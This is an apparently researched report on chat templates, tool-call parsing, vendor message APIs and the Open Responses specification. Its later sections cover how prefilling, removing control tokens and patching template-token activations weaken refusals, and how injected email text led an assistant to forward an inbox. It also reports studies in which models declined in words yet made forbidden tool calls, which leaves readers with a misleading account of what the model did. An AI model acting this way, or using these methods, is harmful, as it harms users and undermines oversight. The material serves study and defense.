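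The wrong parser can miss a model's tool calls. vLLM's documentation recommended the hermes parser for all Qwen2.5 models, but *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* found that it recognized no tool calls from Qwen2.5-Coder at any model size. A community parser and its matching template succeeded on 196 of 200 test cases. The test changed both at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. A mismatch like this can produce a normal response with an empty list of tool calls, which looks the same as a model choosing not to use a tool.

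Engines fail in different ways. In a pilot for *Same Error, Different Recovery*, llama.cpp could not parse Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls in 34 of 85 requests, but it returned a server error each time, so the researchers could count the failures. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, can reject a request before the model runs. Tang and Zheng (2026) explain in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* that Ollama checks the template for tool support, and that it rejected all tool requests to Phi-3 and Gemma-3. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a silent failure in vLLM's reasoning parser, which the Laguna developers had adapted. When the parser received several tokens at once and one of them ended the reasoning, it dropped the text after that token. The developers fixed the problem and contributed the fix to vLLM.

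### Shipping parsing rules with the model

One way to avoid separate parsers is to store the parsing rules with the tokenizer, as Hugging Face already does with templates. Hugging Face's first version of these stored rules, called a response schema, lists the fields of a message and gives each a search pattern. For gpt-oss, one pattern finds the text in the analysis channel and another finds the text in the final channel. A third finds every commentary message addressed to a function, and further patterns extract the function's name and arguments. Parsing with a tokenizer that has no schema produces an error, but TRL has a function that adds one.

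Hugging Face (2026) has since written code for a simpler format called a response template, which mostly specifies the markers before and after each field. The parser reads from the start of the latest assistant message, including any text the chat template put there, so it can detect a think tag that the template opened. The format also has a version number, and the code rejects rules with fields it does not recognize.

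llama.cpp's developers took another approach and derive the parser from the chat template. *Auto-Parser Architecture*, their description of the method, explains that the software renders pairs of nearly identical conversations and compares the results. In one pair the assistant calls two differently named functions, which reveals the text that surrounds a function's name. Comparing one call with two shows how the format separates calls, and comparing a message with and without reasoning exposes the reasoning markers. The software assembles these findings into a parser and, when tools are available, a grammar that can restrict the model's output to valid calls.

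This spares model makers from writing any rules, but it does not work for every template. gpt-oss and a few other models still need dedicated code, and five workarounds correct the analysis for particular templates, which the software recognizes by fragments of their source code. In April 2026 the developers added a separate parser for Gemma 4. The method also relies on models writing their tool calls exactly as the template would, which they don't always do. According to a llama.cpp report that Halloran cites, Nanbeige4.2-3B adds a space after the opening tag in about a quarter of its tool calls, which prevented llama.cpp from recognizing them.

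Response templates and automatic parsers make it easier to use different formats without making the formats more alike. When Hugging Face introduced chat templates, it said it was too late to impose one format because important models had already been trained on different ones. It also opposed a fixed standard on principle, arguing that model makers should be free to try things nobody had thought of yet. Qwen has used that freedom, switching from JSON tool calls in Qwen3 to XML-like tags in Qwen3.5. An application can render both with the same function call because each model's template defines its format.

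## Vendor message APIs and the Open Responses specification

Application developers who call a hosted model use the vendor's message schema and don't handle the model's template or markup directly. The large vendors have each designed their own schema. These schemas put the same information in different places, and one vendor may reject input that another allows.

### One request in several schemas

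Suppose an application's standing instruction is "Answer in one sentence." The user asks "What is the weather in Lima?" and the application offers the model a function called get_weather. The model calls the function, the application runs it and sends back "18°C, cloudy," and the model writes its answer. OpenAI has two APIs that can carry this exchange, the older Chat Completions and the newer Responses. Anthropic's is called Messages.

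| Part of the exchange | Chat Completions | Responses | Anthropic Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer in one sentence." | A message in the list | A top-level "instructions" field, or a message in the list | A top-level "system" field |
| The call to get_weather | Part of an assistant message | An item of type "function_call" | A "tool_use" block in an assistant message |
| "18°C, cloudy" | A message with the role "tool" | An item of type "function_call_output", with no role | A "tool_result" block in a user message |
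| The model's reasoning | No item of its own | An item of type "reasoning" | An encrypted "thinking" block |
| Earlier turns | The caller resends them | The caller resends them or cites the previous response's ID | The caller resends them |

Chat Completions uses messages for both input and output, but in Responses a message is only one type of item, according to OpenAI's guidance for developers who are switching. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, tells customers making the same switch to rename the length limit "max_tokens" to "max_output_tokens" and to read the reply's text from a different field.

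Google's generateContent API differs from Anthropic's even for a request without tools. Jones's *What Open Responses changes for AI developers* shows the same prompt in both formats. Google's request puts the user's text in "parts" inside "contents", the length limit in a separate configuration object, and the model's name in the URL. Anthropic's request puts the length limit and the model's name alongside a list of messages.

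#### System instructions

Anthropic accepted system instructions only in the top-level system field until May 28, 2026, when it began accepting system messages later in the message list, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). It made the change to reduce processing costs. The tool definitions and the system field come before all the messages, so editing either one late in a long conversation makes Anthropic's servers reprocess everything that follows. If a developer adds a system message at the end instead, the servers only have to process the tokens in that message.

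Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* allows a system message that carries text only after a user turn, or after an assistant turn that ends with the result of a tool Anthropic runs itself. The message can't come between a tool call and its result. If system messages conflict, the later one takes precedence, including over the top-level `system` field for the turns that follow. All system messages take precedence over user messages.

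A message's role does not fully determine how a model treats its text. On most Claude models, an application can use a system message after a tool result to pass on something the user typed while the model was working. Anthropic advises against this for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Because it trained both models to resist prompt injections in tool results, they may treat a system message in that position as untrusted text and ignore it. Applications should instead put the user's words in a separate block after the tool result, within the same user message.

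#### Tool results

Anthropic's API puts tool results in user messages, so a program that collects everything with the role "user" from a log would pick up web pages and database records along with what the person typed, unless it also checked the type of each block. Anthropic hasn't published its markup, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude itself receives tool results in a separate turn.

### Reasoning that callers carry but cannot read

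A caller who resends a conversation partway through a task with tools must also resend the model's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both let callers do this without reading the reasoning. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes an option that returns reasoning in encrypted form, for customers who don't let OpenAI store their conversations. Anthropic returns encrypted thinking blocks, which the caller sends back unchanged.

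In August 2026 Anthropic's API began returning an error if the caller had changed the system prompt, the tools or any earlier message since Claude produced one of those blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the aim is to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic says that models trained this way can gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards. Encryption alone had not been enough, because a user who edited the conversation before a thinking block could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

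The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, where Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse. Legitimate applications commonly shorten old turns to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools during a session, and any of these edits can now cause an error. Developers can have the API remove the affected blocks instead, but Claude then continues without that reasoning and may use many more tokens.

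Anthropic also ties blocks to models and accounts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, no other Claude model can read reasoning from these two, although these two can read reasoning from several others. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the API drops the blocks and the request succeeds. The response lists the dropped blocks only if the caller has turned on a beta feature.

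### Writing the assistant's words

A chat model continues whatever text it receives, so a caller who can write the first words of its answer can steer the rest. This is called prefilling. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* demonstrates it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for "ant". The caller ends the message list with an unfinished assistant message, "The answer is (", and limits the output to one token, and the model returns "C".

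The technique can also make a model less likely to refuse. If the caller writes the first line of a harmful answer as the assistant, the most likely continuation is more of that answer.

Anthropic withdrew prefilling from its public API with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and requests that use it with Claude Fable 5.2 return an error. The migration guide tells developers to use system instructions instead. The system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, suggests that preventing misuse was a likely motive. In it, Anthropic calls prefilling an incomplete turn "more powerful" than inserting complete assistant turns earlier in the conversation. Anthropic kept prefilling available to its own auditing software because it helps elicit a model's descriptions of itself. But it told the model that scores those audits to discount most bad behavior that followed a prefill,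 because outsiders could no longer use prefilling to cause such behavior.

Callers can still invent complete assistant turns. Anthropic's documentation says earlier turns need not come from Claude, so an application can show the model a history in which it has already agreed to something. The audits of Opus 4.6 tested such invented histories and found the model slightly less vulnerable than its predecessor. OpenAI says in its API reference that it presumes the model wrote any assistant message in the input, although the caller controls that history.

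These restrictions apply only to users of the hosted API. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the first words of the assistant's turn and let the model continue from there, as Qwen3's template does when it inserts an empty pair of think tags.

The withdrawal also broke software that was not designed to steer Claude. In the Databricks forum post *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn reported that every conversation ending with an assistant turn failed. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) explains how Agno, a framework for building agents, fixed the same problem. The framework now adds a user message to the end of such conversations, so Claude receives a user turn that the user did not write.

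### How other companies copied the vendors' APIs

Chat Completions became a de facto standard in the same way as ChatML. Other companies wanted their products to work with software written for OpenAI's models, and copying the schema was the easiest way to do that. So many had copied it by January 2026 that Willison, writing in *Open Responses*, said he had hoped a formal standard would be based on it.

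Gateways let developers use the Chat Completions format with more models. A gateway is a service or program that accepts requests in one schema and passes them to models from many vendors. For example, a developer can send a Chat Completions request to Claude Fable 5.1 through the LiteLLM gateway, which maps OpenAI's reasoning effort setting to Anthropic's. A request that prefills the model's reply still fails, because Anthropic has removed that feature.

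OpenAI has been moving features away from its widely copied Chat Completions API. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* notes that from GPT-5.4 on, Chat Completions does not support tool calls when reasoning is off. A clone can still support that combination, but it would then be compatible with behavior that OpenAI no longer offers for its newest models.

Other companies have also adopted Anthropic's schema, partly because developers want to use its coding agent, Claude Code, with other models. Ollama announced an Anthropic-compatible API in January 2026. Databricks has an endpoint for Claude that follows Anthropic's schema, and LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* shows another in its gateway. In InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows*, the AI educator Sam Witteveen predicted that the makers of Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek would train models to be compatible with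 both Anthropic's API and Open Responses. Compatibility depends mostly on the serving software, though, which can accept either schema and convert it into the markup the model was trained on.

### Open Responses

Open Responses is a written specification for the message schema, based on OpenAI's Responses API. It launched on January 15, 2026. Willison called it the standardization effort he had most wanted for language models. He also accepted the Responses API as the starting point, since OpenAI had designed it with reasoning models in mind.

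#### Items and their states

The Open Responses *Specification* represents a conversation as items. The Lima exchange would contain a user message, a function call, a function call output, an assistant message and probably one or more reasoning items. Items can be input or output, so an application can send the model's items back as input for the next turn.

An item is "in_progress" while the model is writing it and "completed" when the model has finished. If the model runs out of tokens first, the item is "incomplete". It must then be the last item, and the whole response is also incomplete. An application can therefore distinguish a tool call that was cut off from one that is ready to run.

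The specification's prose and its machine-readable schema are inconsistent in places. The prose requires every item to have a status, but reasoning items have no status field in the schema that Open Responses (2026) published in April. That schema allows four roles (user, assistant, system and developer), while a description beside it lists eight, including "critic" and "discriminator". There is no tool role, since tool results are a separate type of item. The specification also doesn't rank the roles, so it doesn't define what should happen if system and developer instructions conflict.

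#### Streaming

Most chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it. Open Responses has servers report progress as named events, so software doesn't have to guess what each new piece of text belongs to. For the final answer about Lima, the main events would arrive in this order:

| Event | What it reports |
|---|---|
| `response.output_item.added` | The model has started an assistant message |
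| `response.content_part.added` | An empty piece of text is ready to fill |
| `response.output_text.delta` | The next few characters, repeated until the text ends |
| `response.output_text.done` | The full text |
| `response.content_part.done` | That piece of content is closed |
| `response.output_item.done` | The message is complete |
| `response.completed` | The whole response is complete |

Events carry sequence numbers, which let an application notice a gap.

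#### Extensions and tools

Vendors can add their own items and events if they prefix them with the vendor's name, as in the specification's example "openai:web_search_call". Applications must be able to ignore an unfamiliar event and still reconstruct the response. Items are harder to ignore because they may hold part of the conversation. The specification advises developers not to assume that a conversation containing one vendor's custom items will work on another's server.

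If a vendor runs a tool on its own servers, it should return an item showing how the model called the tool, whether the call succeeded and what the tool returned. This gives the developer a record of an action they could not observe directly.

The "allowed_tools" setting limits which tools the model may call in a particular request. In the specification's example, the model receives definitions for a sales-report tool and an email tool but may call only the first. The server must reject or suppress any call to the second, so the limit holds even if an injected instruction causes the model to try sending an email. Because the tool list stays unchanged, the server can also reuse earlier computation.

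If a developer lets the server shorten a conversation that no longer fits the context window, the Open Responses specification recommends keeping system messages but does not require it. A server could therefore drop the application's safety instructions and still comply. If the developer turns shortening off, a request that is too long must fail.

#### Three fields for reasoning

A reasoning item has three optional fields. The "content" field holds the raw reasoning, "encrypted_content" holds a version that only the provider can read, and "summary" holds a short account meant to be safe to show to users. Providers may fill any combination of these fields or none, so an outside monitor that needs the raw reasoning may get it from one compliant server but not another.

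The April schema lets a server return raw reasoning, but when an application sends the reasoning item back, its content field must be empty. This suits vendors that encrypt reasoning but is awkward for an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which needs its recent reasoning after a tool call. The server would have to either store the reasoning and let the application refer to the earlier response by ID, or put the reasoning in the encrypted field.

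#### Versions and tests

As of late November 2026, Open Responses' *Changelog* (2026) listed two versions, the later one dated April 24. The newer version added a way to keep a connection open across several turns, a method for compacting long conversations, and an optional label that marks an assistant message as commentary or a final answer, much like two of Harmony's channels. According to the schema, omitting this label can worsen the performance of gpt-5.3-codex and later models.

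Open Responses has 17 *Acceptance Tests* that anyone can run against a server, ten in a browser and seven from the command line. They check that the server returns valid objects for tasks such as a tool call, an image or a conversation with several turns. The command-line tests all concern persistent connections. One browser test sends a system message but checks only the shape of the response, so a server that discarded the message could still pass. Willison pointed out in January that there was no equivalent suite for client software.

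### What gateways lose in translation

Open Responses applies to the API, and as Jones notes, adopting it does not require changing or retraining a model. Markup and chat templates therefore stay the same. The specification leaves it to the server to convert items into messages or tokens, so two compliant servers could render the same items differently.

If a model's vendor has not adopted the specification, a gateway converts each request into the vendor's own schema, which has no equivalent for some requests. For example, Open Responses lets a caller require a tool call or turn off reasoning, but Claude Fable 5.2 rejects any request that forces a tool call and doesn't allow reasoning to be turned off. The gateway then has to return an error or relax the requirement without telling the caller.

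Converting a conversation from one vendor's format to another can reverse the priority of its instructions without raising an error. Suppose a company hosting the weather application puts "Give temperatures in Celsius" in a system message. After the user asks about Lima, the application adds a developer message, "Give temperatures in Fahrenheit." OpenAI ranks system above developer, so its models should answer in Celsius. Anthropic's schema has no developer role, so a gateway might put the first instruction in the top-level system field and the second in a system message after the user's question, which Anthropic permits. Under Anthropic's rule, the later instruction takes priority, so Claude should answer in Fahrenheit. The same conversion would let a developer override a host's safety limit. Putting both instructions in the top-level field would avoid the reversal, but the model would no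 longer have separate roles by which to rank them.

Reasoning can also disappear when a gateway switches models mid-conversation. If Claude Fable 5.2 calls get_weather and the gateway sends the next turn to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's API drops the earlier reasoning, so Opus 5.5 gets the weather without the plan behind the request. The loss hardly matters here, but in a long coding task the plan might include the reason for not deleting something. A model from another vendor could not use the encrypted reasoning, because each provider chooses its own encryption.

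Gateways also differ in what they enforce and preserve. OpenRouter tells customers that Anthropic's ban on editing earlier turns may or may not apply to requests sent through its gateway. LiteLLM keeps the summary that Claude produces when it compacts a long conversation, but puts it in a field for provider-specific data, so software that reads only the standard fields would miss it.

### Who has adopted it

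The Open Responses specification is based on OpenAI's own API. Several makers of serving software, including vLLM, Ollama and LM Studio, backed it at launch, and their software lets developers use it with open-weight models without a gateway. The project's website also lists NVIDIA, AWS and Red Hat among its backers, but not Anthropic or Google. Developers can still send Open Responses requests to Claude and Gemini through Databricks, which translates them into each vendor's format. Vercel's gateway also accepts Open Responses requests.

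The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* argues that if the format became the default, competitors would have to adapt, while OpenAI's existing customers would not have to change anything. The absence of OpenAI's main rivals gives this criticism some weight. The article adds that OpenAI gave away no technology that was not already public. Rituraj Pramanik, a developer quoted by InfoQ, found it "slightly ironic" to build an open standard on OpenAI's API but thought it worthwhile if it meant writing fewer adapters.

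The April schema still shows its OpenAI origins. It lists OpenAI's web address as the server and describes the reasoning settings as for "gpt-5 and o-series models only". Other vendors can now propose changes through the project's technical steering committee, and Open Responses has since joined the Agentic AI Foundation, where Jones is a vice president. But the basic design was in place before they could propose changes. A vendor whose API works differently has to translate its features into OpenAI's terms or add them as extensions that portable software may ignore.

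## Does safety training depend on the format?

Markup shows a model who is speaking, and it may also affect whether the model refuses a harmful request. If developers do their safety training in one format, and what the model learns depends partly on that format, then changing the format can weaken refusals even when the request stays the same.

The first premise is easy to accept because a developer has little reason to teach a model another family's markers. Published safety training has also concentrated on refusals, which are normally written as sentences, but a model with tools can do harm by writing a tool call. Only experiments can test the second premise.

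### Removing or replacing the template

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, sent 520 harmful requests to eight models, first in the normal format and then with alterations. They could change the template for only five of the models, because the Claude and Gemini APIs did not allow it. The table shows the share of replies that a moderation model, Llama Guard 2, classified as harmful.

| Model | Own template | No control tokens | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
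|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | Own template |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | Own template | 77.7% |

Removing the control tokens and role labels made all five models less safe. Replacing the template with ChatML left Llama-3 near zero and made Mistral safer than it was in its own format, so for these models, removing the structure was worse for safety than using an unfamiliar one. This may be because a request without markers looks like the start of a document, which the model then continues. Llama-3's tokenizer splits ChatML's markers into ordinary characters, but the words "user" and "assistant" still suggest a conversation. Vicuna's template, which is little more than those two labels in plain text, also left Llama-3 near zero.

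Vicuna and GPT-3.5 don't fit this explanation. ChatML raised Vicuna's share of harmful answers tenfold, and GPT-3.5 did as badly with Vicuna's labels as with no template. Jiang and colleagues rule out vocabulary as the cause, because Vicuna is built on Llama-2's base model and splits the ChatML markers in the same way, yet Llama-2 gave harmful answers only 3.3% of the time. The two models' different post-training seems a more likely cause, but the experiment didn't test it.

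The size of the effect depends on how failures are counted. Jiang and colleagues also counted every reply that lacked a standard refusal phrase as a failure. By that measure, Vicuna failed on 90.6% of requests without control tokens, compared with 40.4% by the moderation model's count. Many replies evidently neither refused nor gave harmful help, as one would expect from a model that has lost track of the conversation, so the lower figures are a better measure of how often the model gives harmful help.

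Removing the control tokens also made existing jailbreaks more effective. GPTFuzzer, a program that generates jailbreak prompts, got harmful answers from Llama-2 on 7.3% of requests in the normal format and 83.3% without the tokens.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) later found the same effect in slightly newer models. It compared chat and non-chat formats on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Without the chat format, the attack success rate rose from 12.2% to 35.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 17.7% to 33.9% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 11.6% to 17.8% for Gemma-2-2B.

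They also removed parts of the template separately. Llama became less safe as they removed more of the template: 16.4% without the tokens that mark boundaries, 22.3% without the role labels and 35.7% with only the bare request. Qwen did worst without role labels, at 48.8%, and better with the bare request, at 32.1%. Gemma changed little in any condition. No single part of the template therefore explains the loss of safety, and removing part of the template can reduce safety more than removing all of it.

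### The tokens between the request and the answer

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) also looked for where refusals arise inside six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They concentrated on the tokens that the template puts after the user's message to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. When a request was harmful, many of the models' attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) shifted attention from the request to these template tokens.

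Leong and colleagues tested the template tokens directly, since a shift in attention does not prove that they matter. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced some of its internal values at the template tokens with values from a harmless request. This pushed the model strongly toward complying, while the same replacement at the request's own tokens had much less effect. When the model wrote complete answers, changing the values at the template tokens alone worked about as well as three established jailbreaks, and sometimes better.

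The template tokens come right before the answer, so a model might gather all kinds of information there, not just information about safety. The experiment shows that refusals pass through those positions, but not that a model needs those particular tokens. The ChatML result suggests that Llama-3, one of the six models, doesn't need them. The position and the cue to answer may matter more than the exact markers.

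Two studies found ways to use safety training's dependence on the format as a defense. Leong and colleagues monitored the model's internal signal of harmfulness throughout its answer and strengthened the signal when it indicated harmful content. For Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 94.3% to 11.9%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes repeating, partway through an answer, the tokens that open an assistant turn. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguishes harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer gets longer, and repeating them can stop a harmful answer after it has started.

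### Fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a chat model for a particular task, and this can weaken its refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) examined how the template affects this weakening. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems and then sent it 400 harmful requests. Some templates included a safety prompt, a system instruction telling the model to be helpful while staying safe.

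| Template in fine-tuning | Template in testing | Mathematics score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Chat markers | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No fine-tuning | Chat markers and safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Chat markers | Chat markers | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | Chat markers and safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Chat markers | Chat markers and safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

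Developers usually train and test a model with the same template to get the best performance. Here that practice removed much of the model's safety, and including the safety prompt in both training and testing reduced safety further. Leaving the prompt out of training and adding it afterward kept nearly all the safety and most of the improvement in mathematics. A plausible explanation is that training on thousands of ordinary questions with a safety prompt teaches the model to answer whatever follows that prompt.

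Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding refusals to the training data also helped, almost eliminating harmful answers to direct requests. It helped less with requests that began as a mathematics problem and ended with something harmful. A model trained and tested with the safety prompt still complied with 12% of those requests, compared with 4% when the prompt was absent from training.

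A safety prompt adds words as well as structure, so this is partly evidence about the effect of instructions. Chat markers also affect refusals. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 2.8% of the requests with the markers and 11.8% without them. Fine-tuning with the markers raised the rate without them to 34.1%, so training in one format also weakened refusals in another.

Budathoki and colleagues studied distillation from a larger model into a smaller one, again using harmless data. Distillation in the chat format raised Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, from 16.0% to 51.4%, while distillation without the format raised it only to 19.2%. They suggest training without the chat template and deploying with it, although models trained that way improved less at following instructions.

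Their other results complicate this advice. When only the small model used the chat template, Gemma's rate rose by about 2 percentage points instead of 35. The damage therefore came from using the template for both models. After training in the chat format, Gemma was also much less safe outside it, at 71.5%.

Methods for repairing a fine-tuned model can also depend on the format. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports that with one such method, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 3.1% of the time when the defender used the same template as the attacker, and 46.3% of the time when the defender used raw text. With the paper's own method, the rate stayed between 2.1% and 2.4% whichever template the attacker used, as long as the defender used the model's normal template.

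### Refusing in text and refusing to act

Tools also change the format, and a model that has learned to refuse in sentences may not have learned to withhold a tool call.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six hosted models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for fields such as medicine and finance. All six sometimes declined a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. When the system prompt included an instruction to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, this happened 219 times in roughly 4,500 jailbreak attempts. Cartagena and Teixeira used the model's final message to judge whether it had declined in words, so in some cases the model may have made the call first and objected after seeing the result.

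*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that in open-weight models, 33.6% of harmful retrieval calls were followed by a refusal in the same turn. Such a refusal doesn't protect anyone if the software has already run the call, and it can mislead people who read only the text of the conversation.

Two other studies compared matched requests with and without tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five open-weight models tools and versions of the harmful requests that each had refused in chat. It used fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as a wire transfer without the required approval. The share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's figure was low partly because it seldom used tools. It made a call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

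Gupta and colleagues reworded the requests to mention the tools, so either the wording or the tools could have caused the difference. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept the harmful request the same and changed the surrounding instructions in steps. The table gives refusal rates for five of the eight open-weight models tested.

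| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools available, told to reply in text | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Instructions to behave as an agent had little effect by themselves. Making tools available lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the instructions still asked for a reply in text, and telling the model to call a tool lowered them further. With tools, Rodríguez and colleagues counted any output containing a call to the relevant function as compliance. A garbled call would probably have counted as a refusal, so the true drop in refusals may be larger.

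The models still recognized harm when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues could read from their internal states whether a request was harmful, with or without tools, but with tools that signal had to be considerably stronger before the models refused. Gupta and colleagues found that tools weakened an internal signal associated with refusal in four of their five models. Restoring this refusal signal to its chat level prevented 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma 3, but only 13% to 34% in the other models. When an unsafe call was prevented, the model usually made no call at all, and the calls that the models still made were mostly unsafe. The refusal signal therefore seems to control whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

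### Newer models, hosted APIs and broader training

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models. The newest models in the tests that removed control tokens date from 2024, and the models in the distillation study had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. None of these experiments can rule out that a current model would refuse just as reliably without its template.

The evidence on tools is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it includes Gemma 4 and the hosted model GPT-5.2. Using a larger model does not appear to be enough to solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues found no relation between a model's size and how often its refusals failed to carry over. In the Rodríguez study, the larger Gemma 4 model lost more of its refusals than the smaller one, 27 points compared with 16.

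Hosted APIs generally prevent users from changing the template, regardless of what the model has learned. OpenAI's API did this for GPT-3.5, but Microsoft's Azure service accepted complete prompts, including the markup, which left the same model exposed. Jiang and colleagues used Azure for their tests. Fixing the template does not help with tools, however, because hosted APIs let developers define their own tools.

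Broader training might remove the dependence on format. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training Vicuna to refuse harmful requests in altered formats. After 20 passes through the data, it gave no harmful answers without control tokens or in ChatML, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, fell from 6.28 to 6.02. They consider this a significant loss because it took Vicuna from about the level of the largest Llama-2 chat model to below the smallest.

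The remedy was also unreliable. After five passes, Vicuna was safe without control tokens but still gave harmful answers to 33.3% of requests in ChatML. When Jiang and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, one version gave harmful answers to 79.5% of requests in ChatML, twice the rate of the untreated model. They tested only formats used in the training, so even the successful version might fail in a new format.

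Results on tool calls are similarly mixed. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports a small pilot in which researchers trained models to refuse in text, with no tool calls in the training data. In three combinations of model and training method, the models also made fewer harmful tool calls and remained useful for harmless requests, but the same method did not work cleanly on every model. Refusal training in one format can therefore carry over to another, but developers cannot assume that it has.

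### Honest mistakes and deliberate misuse

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model gains little from the dependence on format, because they already control the template and can write the beginning of the model's answer. Lyu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on a small amount of harmful data removed a model's refusals. Training a model to refuse in every format would not stop any of this.

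The format's effect on safety matters more to people who deploy models in good faith, because they may not notice that a wrong or missing template has weakened a model's refusals. Ordinary test questions would not reveal the problem. Using ChatML by mistake would have done almost no harm with Llama-3, but with Vicuna it would have made about a third more of the model's answers to harmful requests harmful. The operator could find out only by sending harmful requests through the exact setup that customers will use.

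Fine-tuning a model with its normal template or giving it tools can weaken refusals, even though neither is a mistake. To reduce the effect of fine-tuning, a developer can leave the safety prompt out of training and add it afterward. For models with tools, a safety prompt helps some much more than others. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, it reduced the share of refused requests that led to unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

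## Role markers as a security boundary in tool use

An agent can receive harmful instructions through tool output even if its user never makes a harmful request. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message. The message contains a meeting proposal and an instruction to forward the entire inbox to the sender, and the assistant complies.

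The email reaches the model as a tool result, so its role should tell the model not to take orders from it. The argument that roles are a weak defense has three premises:

1. A model gives text authority according to its role.
2. Signals in the token sequence tell the model which role a piece of text has, and untrusted text is part of the same sequence.
3. Anyone who can imitate those signals in the untrusted text can borrow another role's authority.

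Developers deliberately make the first premise true by training models on an instruction hierarchy. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training conversations have a similar effect, because the assistant in them nearly always follows the system message. The second premise describes how rendering works. The third is an empirical claim whose truth depends on the model, how the server encodes the imitation and what else protects the conversation.

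### The comparison with SQL injection

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) treats prompt injection as a new case of an old security flaw. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type characters that end the intended command and start another. Early payphones had the same flaw. They signaled that a caller had hung up by playing a 2,600 Hz tone on the voice line, so callers could get free calls by playing that tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box.

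In both cases, engineers solved the problem by separating control from data. With a prepared statement, the site sends the database a fixed command and passes the visitor's text separately. The database never reads that text as a command, whatever characters it contains.

A server can guarantee that no text from a web page becomes a control token, just as a prepared statement guarantees that a database treats a visitor's input as data. The comparison fails for the rest of the page's content, because a database has a grammar that determines what counts as a command, while a language model processes instructions and data with the same network and may obey a sentence that contains no markers. The model is also often supposed to act on what it reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to complete the tasks listed in an email, which it couldn't do if it treated the email as inert data.

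### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of synthetic examples. In the first, the lower-ranked instructions were compatible with the higher-ranked ones. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For web browsing, they trained another model to insert distracting instructions into search results, and treated every instruction in a result as one GPT-3.5 Turbo should ignore.

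Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack absent from training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Explaining the ranking in a system message, without any training, worked much less well. The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

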